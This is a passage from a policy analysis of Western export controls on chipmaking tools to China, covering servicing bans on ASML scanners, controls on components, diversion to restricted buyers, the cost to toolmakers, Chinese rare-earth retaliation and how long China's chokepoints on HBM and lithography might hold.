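Hindustan Times still gives the best current estimate of China's immersion DUV fleet, at least 340 machines. IO+ gives a slightly lower figure, and the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) gives only a rough figure of several hundred. Some of these estimates are for "DUV machines", a term that also covers the older dry models.

Sales data suggest that the figure of 340 covers only immersion machines. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide in 2024, including 129 immersion models. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, buyers in China took 70% of the immersion machines and 64% of the dry ones, or roughly 90 and 157. If 340 covered both types, nearly three-quarters of the fleet would have arrived in 2024 alone.

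Two larger numbers also circulate. In 2023 ASML's China president said that the company had 1,400 machines installed there, but that figure included measuring tools, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). A forecast of 600 DUV machines in China by 2025 was a mistranslation. ASML told Tom's Hardware that 600 was its target for yearly production worldwide (*ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*, 2023).

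### What wears out

An immersion scanner gets its light from a laser that fires thousands of pulses a second through a gas containing argon and fluorine. The gas degrades, so someone has to keep replacing it, and the electrodes erode until an engineer swaps the whole chamber. Ultraviolet light slowly damages the lenses. The stage that carries the wafer and the sensors that track it drift slightly, so engineers regularly print test wafers, measure how well the layers line up, and recalibrate. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at fabs for this work. A scanner also needs specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does itself.

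Etching tools wear more because the electrically charged gas that removes material from the wafer also erodes the inside of the chamber. Every few weeks, depending on the process, technicians open the chamber, clean it, replace the worn rings around the wafer and run dummy wafers until the results are stable. Less often, they replace the electrostatic chuck or the generator that powers the gas. A fab's own staff can do much of this work if they can get the parts.

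### Who may do the work

American firms still need a licence to service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, while Dutch and Japanese firms may continue servicing them. According to PC Gamer's *The US seeks not just to block China's access*, the US government asked ASML in April 2024 to stop servicing advanced machines in China. ASML was still servicing them in late 2025.

ASML is allowed to do basic maintenance but not to upgrade a scanner's performance beyond narrow thresholds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which relies on a Financial Times report. Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said the company can service most Chinese tools, but not with American spare parts, as Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* reports.

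In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied to BIS for licences to send such items to its own repair subsidiaries in China and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that the House committee links to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications that the committee reviewed. ASML could generally still supply the same customers from the Netherlands, and it was expanding its repair centre in Beijing.

The Dutch and Japanese governments could not end this difference just by listing more machines. Their laws on services mainly concern weapons of mass destruction, so the governments might need new legislation to stop a local employee from repairing a scanner with parts already in China.

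The House committee suggests that Washington could act alone. An existing American rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids servicing an item that was exported illegally. BIS could announce that advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired illegally exported tools, so that people of any nationality would need a licence to work on those tools. CNAS makes a similar legal argument. But the toolmakers shipped many of these machines lawfully, and the committee did not allege any violation, so a broad presumption of illegality would invite a challenge.

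### Would the fabs stop within a year?

CNAS expects that cutting off maintenance would "significantly degrade" China's immersion fleet within a year. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the affected tools would be inoperable by then. The first claim could be true without the second, because a scanner that misses two six-monthly services may work more slowly or align its layers less accurately without stopping. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at CSIS, expected the equipment to degrade inexorably while its owners fought "a sort of rearguard action" to keep it going.

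The owners would have plenty of help. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit most of their field engineers for China locally, and ChinaTalk points out that these engineers would still be there if the companies left, probably on higher pay. Unauthorised suppliers already sell parts for chipmaking tools. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have upgraded some of ASML's scanners, using independent engineers to install stages, optics and sensors from the secondary market. Beijing RSLaser could supply replacement light sources, though it isn't clear how well they would perform.

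There is also some evidence that fabs can keep running after toolmakers withdraw support. American toolmakers pulled their staff from advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, yet SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips the following year and still makes Huawei's AI processors. The comparison is imperfect because BIS may have licensed some work, Japanese tools may have filled gaps, and an etching tool is easier to keep running than a scanner. The House committee also found that China's advanced logic capacity had grown little.

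Chinese fabs could also strip some scanners for parts to keep others alive. AEI reports that Huawei wants 1.6 million logic dies, the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, in 2026. It gives each scanner a theoretical limit of 2.4 million exposures a year. Suppose that a scanner achieves half of that, a wafer needs 120 exposures, and each wafer yields 20 good dies:

wafers = 1,600,000 / 20 = 80,000

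scanners = 80,000 × 120 / 1,200,000 = 8

These are rough assumptions, but even if they understate the need by a factor of five, 40 scanners would be enough. If half of China's 340 machines failed every year, about 42 would be left after three years. A government could therefore keep AI chips in production for some time by giving up production of other chips. It would have to move parts and engineers between companies, and the best-aligned machines, which multi-patterning needs most, might be the hardest to maintain. If a part such as the laser chamber wore out in every scanner at once, this strategy would fail unless replacements were available.

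A servicing ban would therefore probably hurt ordinary production before it hurt Huawei's. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that an abrupt cutoff would reduce output at CXMT and YMTC, China's main memory makers, and raise memory prices elsewhere. A ban confined to fabs making advanced logic chips would avoid some of that damage, but those fabs could seek parts and engineers from plants the ban didn't cover.

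Withdrawing ASML's engineers might also help their Chinese competitors. A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the scanners apart to learn from them. But CNAS argues that China has few top lithography engineers, so the more of them it needs for old scanners, the fewer it can spare for the Chinese-made immersion machine described in The Next Web's *China’s homegrown DUV chip tool now has a name*. Both effects are likely, and which is larger depends on how many engineers China can train.

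### Controlling the parts

A control on components can affect both machines already installed and new tools made by Chinese companies. The House committee found that toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies. A Chinese toolmaker that could not import these components would have to develop them as well as the machine.

| Part | What it does | Main foreign makers | Governments with power over exports |
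|---|---|---|---|
| DUV light source | Produces the scanner's laser pulses | Cymer (US, owned by ASML), Gigaphoton (Japan) | United States, Japan |
| Scanner optics | Shape the light and focus the pattern | Zeiss (Germany); Nikon for its own machines (Japan) | Germany, Japan |
| Electrostatic chuck | Holds the wafer flat | Shinko Electric, NGK, Kyocera, TOTO (Japan) | Mainly Japan |
| Power generator | Energises the gas in etching and some deposition tools | MKS, Advanced Energy (US), Trumpf (Germany), Comet (Switzerland) | United States, Germany, Switzerland |

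The two foreign makers of light sources, Cymer and Gigaphoton, are substitutes. If the United States stopped Cymer's deliveries but Japan allowed Gigaphoton's, a fab might still get a laser. ChinaTalk found that nobody knew whether the two companies would keep delivering under the MATCH Act if ASML could no longer work on the scanner.

Controls on parts would give Germany more power than it has over new scanners, because ASML may forward a spare lens to China without building it into anything. If Germany required a licence to export that lens directly to China, EU law would let it require one for exports through ASML too, as long as the exporter or the authorities knew where the lens was going. CNAS wants to add Germany to the American, Dutch and Japanese arrangement for its optics, and South Korea for its high-bandwidth memory.

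Parts are much harder to control than whole machines. There are far more of them, many have ordinary uses, and an inspector may struggle to tell a like-for-like replacement from one that improves the machine. Tom's Hardware's *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm* reports that, after ASML sold equipment to a Chinese company with military ties, the Dutch foreign ministry said not every part is sensitive enough to need a licence. AEI would control complete scanners first, because assembling one from separately bought components is slow and difficult. But parts matter most for the machines already in China, and a short list of parts that wear out and have few makers would be easier to enforce than a long one.

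### How tools reach restricted buyers

Diversion can occur without smuggling, since a toolmaker may lawfully sell a machine to an unlisted plant that then shares its output, staff or equipment with a listed one. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* describes two neighbouring buildings joined by a bridge for moving wafers. One was on the Entity List for making advanced logic chips, while the other could import tools for older chips. The toolmaker could not tell from the sale alone what would later cross the bridge.

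New companies can also take over the role of listed ones. SemiAnalysis estimated that a network of fabs around Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, enough to make it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. The House committee traced three chipmakers, including SwaySure, and the toolmaker SiCarrier to one investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen. The United States did not list SwaySure until December 2024.

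In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. That November it suspended the rule for a year under a trade truce with China. Even if the rule were in force, it would not cover companies that cooperate without owning each other, which the House committee considers common in China. A countrywide control on the machine would cover those companies too.

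### What the toolmakers sold

In October 2025 the House committee reported on five toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML, and Tokyo Electron. Five Chinese chipmakers on American restriction lists were among each toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers. Some of these lists only restrict investment or identify military companies, so a sale to a listed firm did not necessarily need a licence.

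Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to such firms fell by 56%, to $786 million, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. In 2024 ASML sold these firms $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion. These figures count only buyers that were on a list at the time.

The committee sees this as evidence that American controls put American firms at a disadvantage, and the figures partly support it. American sales fell by about $1 billion, while the two foreign companies gained at least $2.8 billion, so most of their growth cannot have come from sales that American firms lost. ASML also has no American rival in its main business. Tokyo Electron would be the clearest case of backfilling, because it competes directly with all three American firms. Part of the foreign increase may reflect Washington's addition of YMTC and others to the list in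 December 2022, since sales to them counted only from then on.

Lam's figures show how quickly purchases can move to unlisted buyers. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to firms already on a list fell by about $900 million, while its sales to firms that Washington had not yet listed, but would by February 2025, rose by about $2 billion. The committee says only that Lam "may have" redirected sales, and it did not look for illegal conduct.

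Washington also approved some of this trade. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were still pending or were returned without a decision. Most of the approved items were probably for older chips. If Washington asked an ally to stop supplying SMIC, the ally could fairly ask to see this record first.

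### Enforcing the rules together

ASML argues that a supplier can't judge which Chinese chipmakers should face controls, and that national security is a matter for governments. Under a common list of buyers, the same chipmakers would face controls whichever toolmaker supplied them. EU countries can restrict named firms only through sanctions law. They could instead require a licence for every buyer of a particular tool or part and use a shared confidential list when deciding on applications. Exporters would know less in advance, and a wrongly listed buyer would find it harder to object.

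Governments would also need to tell one another about the sales they refuse, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do, and about applications that have stalled. BIS had neither approved nor refused ASML's applications for SwaySure and SiEn, so there was no refusal to report, but the delay had much the same effect.

End-use checks are meant to show whether a machine stays at its licensed location. The House committee wants toolmakers to inspect customers' fabs regularly, sell only to the final user, and fit suitable machines with location tracking. ASML already monitors its EUV machines remotely. In 2026 American officials suspected that one of them had reached China. According to Jacobs in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, ASML replied that 314 were in use worldwide and 26 were out of service, none of them in China, and that it could detect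 any loss of connection. The officials also said, without giving public evidence, that ASML had shipped equipment related to EUV machines to China, which ASML denied. A joint inspection team with access to both sides' records could have tested these claims.

The same monitoring would be harder for immersion scanners if ASML had to stop servicing them, because its engineers are often the only outsiders who regularly see the machines. The House committee would still allow licences for servicing that helps to protect the integrity of a controlled machine.

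Penalties also have to be similar across countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced in February that Applied Materials would pay about $252 million for illegal exports to SMIC, the second-largest penalty in the agency's history. BIS had told the company in September 2020 that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain equipment. According to Kharon, BIS alleged that Applied had partly built dozens of ion implanters (machines that fire charged atoms into silicon) in the United States, finished them in South Korea and shipped them to SMIC without a licence. The BIS order lists 56 shipments or attempted shipments between November 2020 and July 2022.

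Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) values the goods at $126 million and describes the penalty, twice that amount, as the legal maximum. The company must also carry out two internal audits. Whether such a penalty deters others depends on their chance of getting caught. If a toolmaker earns a profit of 40% on an illegal sale and risks a fine of twice the price, the sale loses money on average once the chance of a fine exceeds:

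0.4 / 2 = 20%

If a partner country capped its fines at half the price, the chance of being fined would have to exceed 80% to deter violations. A toolmaker with factories in both countries would then have a reason to ship from the more lenient one.

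## Sharing the cost and withstanding retaliation

Toolmakers that obey export controls lose sales, and their countries may lose supplies if China retaliates. If one country loses much more than its partners, its government has a reason to weaken its rules or settle separately with Beijing. For the group to last, its members therefore have to know who will bear the losses and whether the others will help.

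### How much toolmakers earn in China

Published figures for China's share of ASML's sales differ because some count only machines while others include servicing and upgrades. ASML's quarterly figures by country cover machines, and on that measure China's share was 42% in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Edge Singapore. For all of 2025, IO+ puts China at 33% of revenue, while AllMind's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?* gives about 29% of group sales. Both annual figures can be right if the 33% is a share of machine sales.

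The same confusion affects the 2026 figures. Hindustan Times reports that China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months. ASML sold €21.2 billion of machines and €8.5 billion of services over those months, according to Europa Press' *ASML gana un 57% más hasta septiembre* (2026), so 19% is either about €4.0 billion of machine sales or €5.7 billion of total revenue. The lower figure is more likely, because The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China* reports that China's share of machine sales was 14% in the second quarter and 23% in the third.

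The other toolmakers' figures cover all sales. Tokyo Electron's figure comes from Envalith, a financial data site. Applied Materials' figures come from the company's results in Applied Materials (2025) and Applied Materials (2026), except for the latest quarter, which is from The Straits Times' *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand* (2026).

| Company | Sales counted | Period | China's share |
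|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Machines | 2025 | 33% |
| ASML | All | 2025 | About 29% |
| ASML | Machines | January–September 2026 | 19% |
| Tokyo Electron | All | Year to March 2026 | 34.1% |
| Applied Materials | All | Year to October 2025 | 30% |
| Applied Materials | All | Quarter to July 2026 | 28% |
| Applied Materials | All | Quarter to October 2026 | 25% |
| Lam Research, KLA | All | Year to June 2025 | About a third each |

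China's share of a company's sales can fall even when its sales there grow. In its latest quarter, Applied sold 35% more to China than a year earlier, but its sales elsewhere grew faster.

American firms have already paid part of the cost. Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said restrictions had closed off the equivalent of about 10% of the Chinese market in fiscal 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025, TrendForce reports.

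### What an immersion ban would cost ASML

Suppose ASML could no longer sell immersion scanners to China or service any of its machines there. The company expects revenue of about €44.5 billion in 2026. If servicing income in the fourth quarter matches the third, machines will bring in about €32.6 billion of that. Finance chief Roger Dassen expects China to account for about 20% of machine revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026).

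The ban would not cover dry DUV scanners or older models, so we assume that immersion scanners make up 80% of Chinese purchases by value. IO+ reports that the service revenue at risk is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, or about €1.1 billion.

machines = 32.6 × 0.20 × 0.80 ≈ €5.2 billion

machines and servicing = 5.2 + 1.1 = €6.3 billion

That is about 14% of revenue. At its expected gross margin of 56%, ASML would lose €3.5 billion of profit before research and overheads. If it kept spending on those unchanged, and its operating margin for the year without the loss was 44%, as in the third quarter, operating profit would fall by about 18%. AllMind reports that Bank of America estimates a similar ban would reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating profit by 16–17%. IO+ attributes the same percentages to Dassen.

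These estimates assume that nobody else buys the scanners. But ASML expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and some customers want to order for 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). If other customers took half the scanners, the loss would drop to €3.7 billion, or 8% of revenue. Parameter cites one analyst who expects revenue to fall by a single-digit percentage and another who expects earnings per share to fall by up to 10%.

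A ban would therefore cost much less during the present boom than in a slump. TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025) reports that Tokyo Electron similarly expects equipment for advanced chips to make up for falling sales in China. ASML could not shift its servicing business to other customers in the same way, because the machines are already in China.

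### Why governments weigh the cost differently

A €6.3 billion loss equals roughly 0.5% of annual Dutch output but only about 0.02% of American output. The Dutch figure overstates the damage to the Netherlands, since ASML buys many of its parts abroad. The difference in scale still helps explain why the Dutch and American governments can disagree about whether the same ban is expensive.

The United States also sees China as its main military rival and may have to fight it over Taiwan. The Netherlands has no comparable military role in Asia. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, has tried to persuade the Dutch that the threat is also commercial. He told the newspaper FD that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market. Dutch ministers have to weigh that future loss against the immediate loss from a ban, which ASML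 says would speed up its Chinese rivals.

Lost scanner orders would reduce revenue at Germany's Zeiss and Trumpf. Germany also has a large car industry that sells to China and needs Chinese magnets and cheap chips, so retaliation could cost it more than the lost scanner orders.

Japan has more reason than the Netherlands to support the controls, but also more reason to fear their cost and Chinese retaliation. It is close to Taiwan and hosts American bases that China might attack in a war. However, Tokyo Electron depends more on Chinese buyers than ASML does, and Japanese manufacturers need Chinese rare earths.

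### China's counter-controls

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, after Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls on chipmaking tools. Gallium goes into power electronics and radio chips, and germanium into infrared optics and optical fibre. Gallium prices rose sharply as buyers looked for other sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to American government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

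In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. The ban followed new American rules on HBM and chipmaking tools. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most countries, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths.

In October 2025 China went much further, with new rules covering products that contained even traces of certain rare earths, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). The rules resembled the American de minimis rule in that a small amount of Chinese material could mean a company outside China needed a Chinese licence.

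Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in South Korea at the end of that month to an exchange. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* sets out the main terms. China would suspend the October rules for a year. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule, which had extended the Entity List to listed firms' subsidiaries in September, and halve a 20% tariff imposed over fentanyl. China also suspended its ban on mineral exports to American buyers.

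The exchange left the status of the older licensing rules unclear. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an American trade law firm, the White House claimed China had in effect removed its earlier controls, but press sources suggested otherwise. By December 2025 China was issuing general licences, which cover repeated shipments, but Trivium China's *Rare earth general licenses, soybean purchases show durability of US-China trade truce* reports that nobody outside the government knew how many exporters had them.

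In November 2026 China extended both suspensions by two months. The pause on the October rules now runs until 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The pause on the minerals ban runs until 27 January, and Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that general licensing and a ban on exports to American military users remain in force. Two months gives manufacturers little time to change suppliers. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief, why firms may not reverse* (2026) cites research on the 2018–19 trade conflict which found that American firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier.

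IO+ reports that China also adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten foreign firms with heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with other countries' sanctions. If ASML stopped servicing a Chinese fab because of American law, it could face penalties in China, where it has staff and repair centres.

### Nexperia and Japan

In 2025 a dispute over one Dutch chipmaker, Nexperia, spread quickly. Nexperia is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech and makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over major decisions at the company, saying it feared the loss of technology and production to China. It acted the day after Washington issued the Affiliates Rule, which would have covered Nexperia because Wingtech was on the Entity List. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

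China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips. Carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America warned of shortages, and Honda cut production. The chips were cheap and basic, but carmakers could not approve replacements quickly enough.

The dispute eased partly through the American trade deal with China. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to resume trade from Nexperia's plants. China then exempted civilian shipments, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. By then the Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to the main Chinese plant, so the political settlement did not restore the company's normal operations.

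In January 2026, China separately banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users or for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's armed forces. China was responding to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remark that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Chip controls did not prompt the ban, but a Japanese minister considering tighter controls would have to allow for further restrictions on the same materials. In late November it was still unclear whether Japan would get relief on rare earths like that given to the United States, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

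### A chokepoint run by one government

A government that controls a chokepoint alone can tighten or relax its rules without consulting anyone. China has this power over rare earths, with more than two-thirds of mining and more than 90% of processing, according to Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe. Beijing announced sweeping rules on 9 October and suspended them on 7 November, and the United States suspended an export control in return.

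The October rules threatened every country that supplied chipmaking tools, which might have brought those countries together. But Washington negotiated the suspension in exchange for a concession on one of its own rules, and the other governments benefited without having a say in the deal.

China's relief varied by country. It suspended the October rules worldwide, but the minerals ban had targeted only the United States, so its suspension applied only there. The White House said the general licences would benefit American users and their suppliers around the world, so a German or Japanese company had a better claim to one if it sold to American customers. This unequal relief gave each ally a reason to seek its own terms from Beijing.

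The rare-earth rules did not break up the coalition, however. Washington suspended a recent extension of its controls but kept its main restrictions on chipmaking tools, and the Dutch and Japanese governments kept theirs. China showed that it could stop or reverse a new measure, but not that it could force several governments to abandon established ones.

Using the chokepoint also gave China's customers a reason to find other suppliers. Japan had done this after Chinese rare-earth shipments stopped during a territorial dispute in 2010. It built up stocks and financed the Australian producer Lynas, and over the following decade China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%. But Japan was still vulnerable when China imposed new restrictions in 2026.

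### What partners can offer one another

Compensation is the most direct way to share the cost. In the ASML example, if other customers bought half of the scanners, the company would lose about €2.1 billion of profit before research and overheads. If the United States, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands covered that loss in proportion to the size of their economies, the Dutch would pay about 3%, or some €65 million, and the United States about three-quarters.

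But voters might object to paying a company that earned €10.6 billion in nine months. Officials would also have to estimate what China would have bought without the ban, and every toolmaker would have a reason to exaggerate that figure. Compensation might make more sense for small parts makers, or as insurance that paid out only in a slump. The governments that restricted tools in 2023 announced no such joint scheme. In 2024 the Dutch government committed €2.5 billion, without its export-control partners, to housing, transport and training around Eindhoven, partly to keep ASML in the country.

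Shared research funding would help replace the Chinese revenue that now supports toolmakers' research, and the research would still be useful to them if the controls ended. The closest working examples are commercial. Applied Materials, for example, is recruiting partners for a research centre, and in August 2026 it announced that Japan's Screen would join to work on wafer cleaning. The partnership brings an American and a Japanese toolmaker together, but it doesn't compensate either company for sales lost because of a government's decision.

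Supply guarantees address retaliation more directly. Partners can hold stocks of gallium and magnets, agree who gets them in a shortage, and promise to buy from new refineries even if China cuts its prices. Western governments have funded new sources, but in late 2025 Tom's Hardware reported that none was likely to reach large scale within a year. Guarantees therefore offer little protection until the stockpiles or refineries exist.

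Mutual aid means that partners support whichever country China singles out. The closest precedent is from 2021, when Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name and China responded by blocking much of its trade with Lithuania. Taiwan set up a $200 million investment fund and a $1 billion credit programme in response. The EU brought a case at the World Trade Organization but later let it lapse. Lithuania got some money and diplomatic support, but its partners made no threat strong enough to make China reverse course quickly. The EU has since adopted the Anti-Coercion Instrument, but it would not protect Japan or any other partner outside the EU.

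Pax Silica is a looser grouping that covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign the declaration there. The declaration, which is not binding, gives members a forum for planning investment and securing supplies, but it does not create a compensation fund or oblige them to help a member facing retaliation. A country deciding whether to restrict exports of its best-selling machine would need a firmer promise of support.

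### When more members make a control sturdier

Adding members can spread the damage from retaliation, but it also gives China more governments to target. Suppose China can inflict losses of €12 billion a year and divide them as it likes among three governments, which will give way if their losses exceed €10 billion, €6 billion and €3 billion respectively.

| | Losses needed to break the control | Result |
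|---|---|---|
| Each government controls an essential part | More than €19 billion | Holds |
| The countries make competing machines and bear losses separately | More than €3 billion | Fails |
| The countries make competing machines and share losses | More than €19 billion | Holds |

If every part is essential, China has to make all three governments give way before it can buy the machine. If the countries make competing machines, China can concentrate on the most exposed government and buy from that country. A fourth government that can bear only €1 billion would raise the first and third figures to €20 billion and lower the second to €1 billion. Mutual aid therefore matters most for etching and deposition tools, because several countries make them.

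The example simplifies both sides. One defector may not have enough factories to replace all the missing tools. China may not have to divide a fixed amount of damage among the members, since a worldwide ban on rare earth exports would hurt them all at once. But Chinese exporters would then lose all their foreign customers, and the other governments would have a common grievance. Pressure on one country would lose China fewer sales and be easier to withdraw.

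It can also be hard to predict which member is most exposed. In October 2025 the United States gave up a control, although it has the largest economy in the group and had pressed the others to be stricter.

Sharing legal control over exports can protect a smaller member of a coalition from retaliation. ASML needs both Dutch and American permission to sell EUV scanners to China, so Beijing would gain little by forcing only the Dutch government to approve a sale. Dutch ministers can truthfully say that they cannot allow the sale alone, though Beijing might still punish the Netherlands.

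A group could also agree that no member may trade away a joint control to end retaliation against itself. If the Affiliates Rule had been a joint control, Washington would have needed its partners' consent to suspend it. The partners might well have agreed, because their own factories also needed the rare earths.

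## Estimating how long the chokepoint will last

To judge whether a control is worth the lost sales and Chinese retaliation, governments need to know roughly how many years it will work. China can weaken a control by drawing on stockpiles, getting more out of older machines, building substitutes or designing chips that don't need the restricted item, and it is doing all four at very different speeds.

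### Memory stockpiles and Chinese HBM

Chinese firms built up more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. That was enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend processors, and Epoch expects the supply to run out in 2026. The control therefore took about two years to have its full effect. Stockpiled machines delay a control for much longer. China's 7-nanometre chips came from ASML machines bought before the restrictions, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*

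Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026. About 430,000 use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025, and another 80,000 use more recently smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM, mostly from CXMT.

The other 750,000 don't use HBM. When an AI model processes a prompt, it does a lot of calculation for each piece of data it fetches, so slower memory does little harm. Memory speed matters much more when the model generates an answer, because it has to fetch its weights again and again. Huawei therefore made one version of its Ascend 950 for processing prompts, with ordinary low-power memory, and is saving its scarce HBM for a second version.

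Epoch uses estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Yet if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its processors would provide about 1% of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2028. Under optimistic assumptions, Huawei's output in 2030 would reach 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output. The control could last into the 2030s if its aim is to keep China's output far below America's, but it has already failed if the aim is to keep China from making any AI chips with HBM.

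### What SMIC can do with immersion machines

SMIC's newest process, N+3, fits slightly more transistors per unit area than TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor and measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 108 million for N6. SMIC appears to use quadruple patterning for the densest layers. The fab prints a line, coats its sides with a thin film and removes the original, which leaves two narrower lines. Repeating the process leaves four, so a pattern printed every 128 nanometres ends up repeating every 32.

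N6 is several generations old, and Huawei's chip uses much more power than current rival chips. Analysts disagree about how much denser SMIC can make its chips. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could still reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's N5, but with more masks, higher costs and less room for error.

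Large chips are also harder to make than phone chips, because each has more area in which a defect can fall. If defects fall at random, the yield (the share of working chips) is roughly:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of 0.14 for the defect density of SMIC's 7-nanometre process, which we take as defects per square centimetre. At that density, a 140-square-millimetre phone chip would have a yield of 82%, and a 665-square-millimetre die, the size in Huawei's 2025 AI processor, would have a yield of 39%. Huawei cut its dies to about 400 square millimetres for the Ascend 950, which would raise the yield to 57%. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights expects yields on SMIC's N+3 process to be too low for large data-centre chips, but smaller dies partly avoid that problem.

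### The cost of a 40% yield

Industry insiders report a 40% yield on older machines, half the usual 80%, so a fab using them needs more wafers and more scanner time. To make a million good dies at 100 dies per wafer, it would need 25,000 wafers instead of 12,500. Each wafer also needs one exposure per mask. Tom's Hardware cites a comparison in which the densest layers of a 7-nanometre chip take about 19 masks with immersion DUV alone, and about 10 when the fab also has EUV. For those layers, the fab would need about 475,000 exposures with DUV alone at 40% yield, compared with about 125,000 with EUV at 80%.

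| | 80% yield, with EUV | 40% yield, immersion DUV only |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 12,500 | 25,000 |
| Exposures per wafer, densest layers | 10 | 19 |
| Total exposures, densest layers | 125,000 | 475,000 |
| Scanner time at 330 wafers an hour | 379 hours | 1,439 hours |

The fab needs twice as many wafers and 3.8 times as much scanner time for these layers. Scanner time only doubles for the simpler layers, which need the same number of exposures in either case. The table uses the speed of ASML's best immersion machines, as reported by Tom's Hardware, for all exposures, including EUV, so the comparison of hours is approximate.

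A low yield is expensive, but it doesn't exhaust China's scanner capacity. One scanner running nonstop could do even 1,439 hours of work in two months, and China has at least 340 scanners. This fits Epoch's finding that HBM, not the supply of logic dies, limits Huawei's output. Scanner time may be scarcer at CXMT, which has no EUV and needs multi-patterning for its advanced memory. A ban on immersion machines could therefore restrict AI chips more by limiting memory production than by limiting SMIC's output.

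### How much equipment China buys at home

Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Yole Group gives 8% for 2021 and projects 39% for 2030. *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) reports a higher figure from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, 35% for 2025, up ten points in a year. The association may count tools differently, and it has an interest in showing progress, but all three sources show the share rising.

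Beijing has reportedly told chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. YMTC's third plant in Wuhan has already passed that level, according to Tom's Hardware. Before the 2022 restrictions, about half of YMTC's equipment came from the United States.

An average across all types of equipment doesn't show Chinese firms' share of the tools that matter most. Chinese firms supply more than 40% of etching and deposition equipment by the association's count, but no EUV machines. Tom's Hardware puts their share of lithography at about 18% in 2025. Almost all of that must be simpler machines, because SMIC only began testing a Chinese immersion scanner that September.

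### From a prototype to volume production

A working lithography prototype can be more than a decade away from volume production. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration tools in 2006, and chipmakers began commercial production with EUV in 2019.

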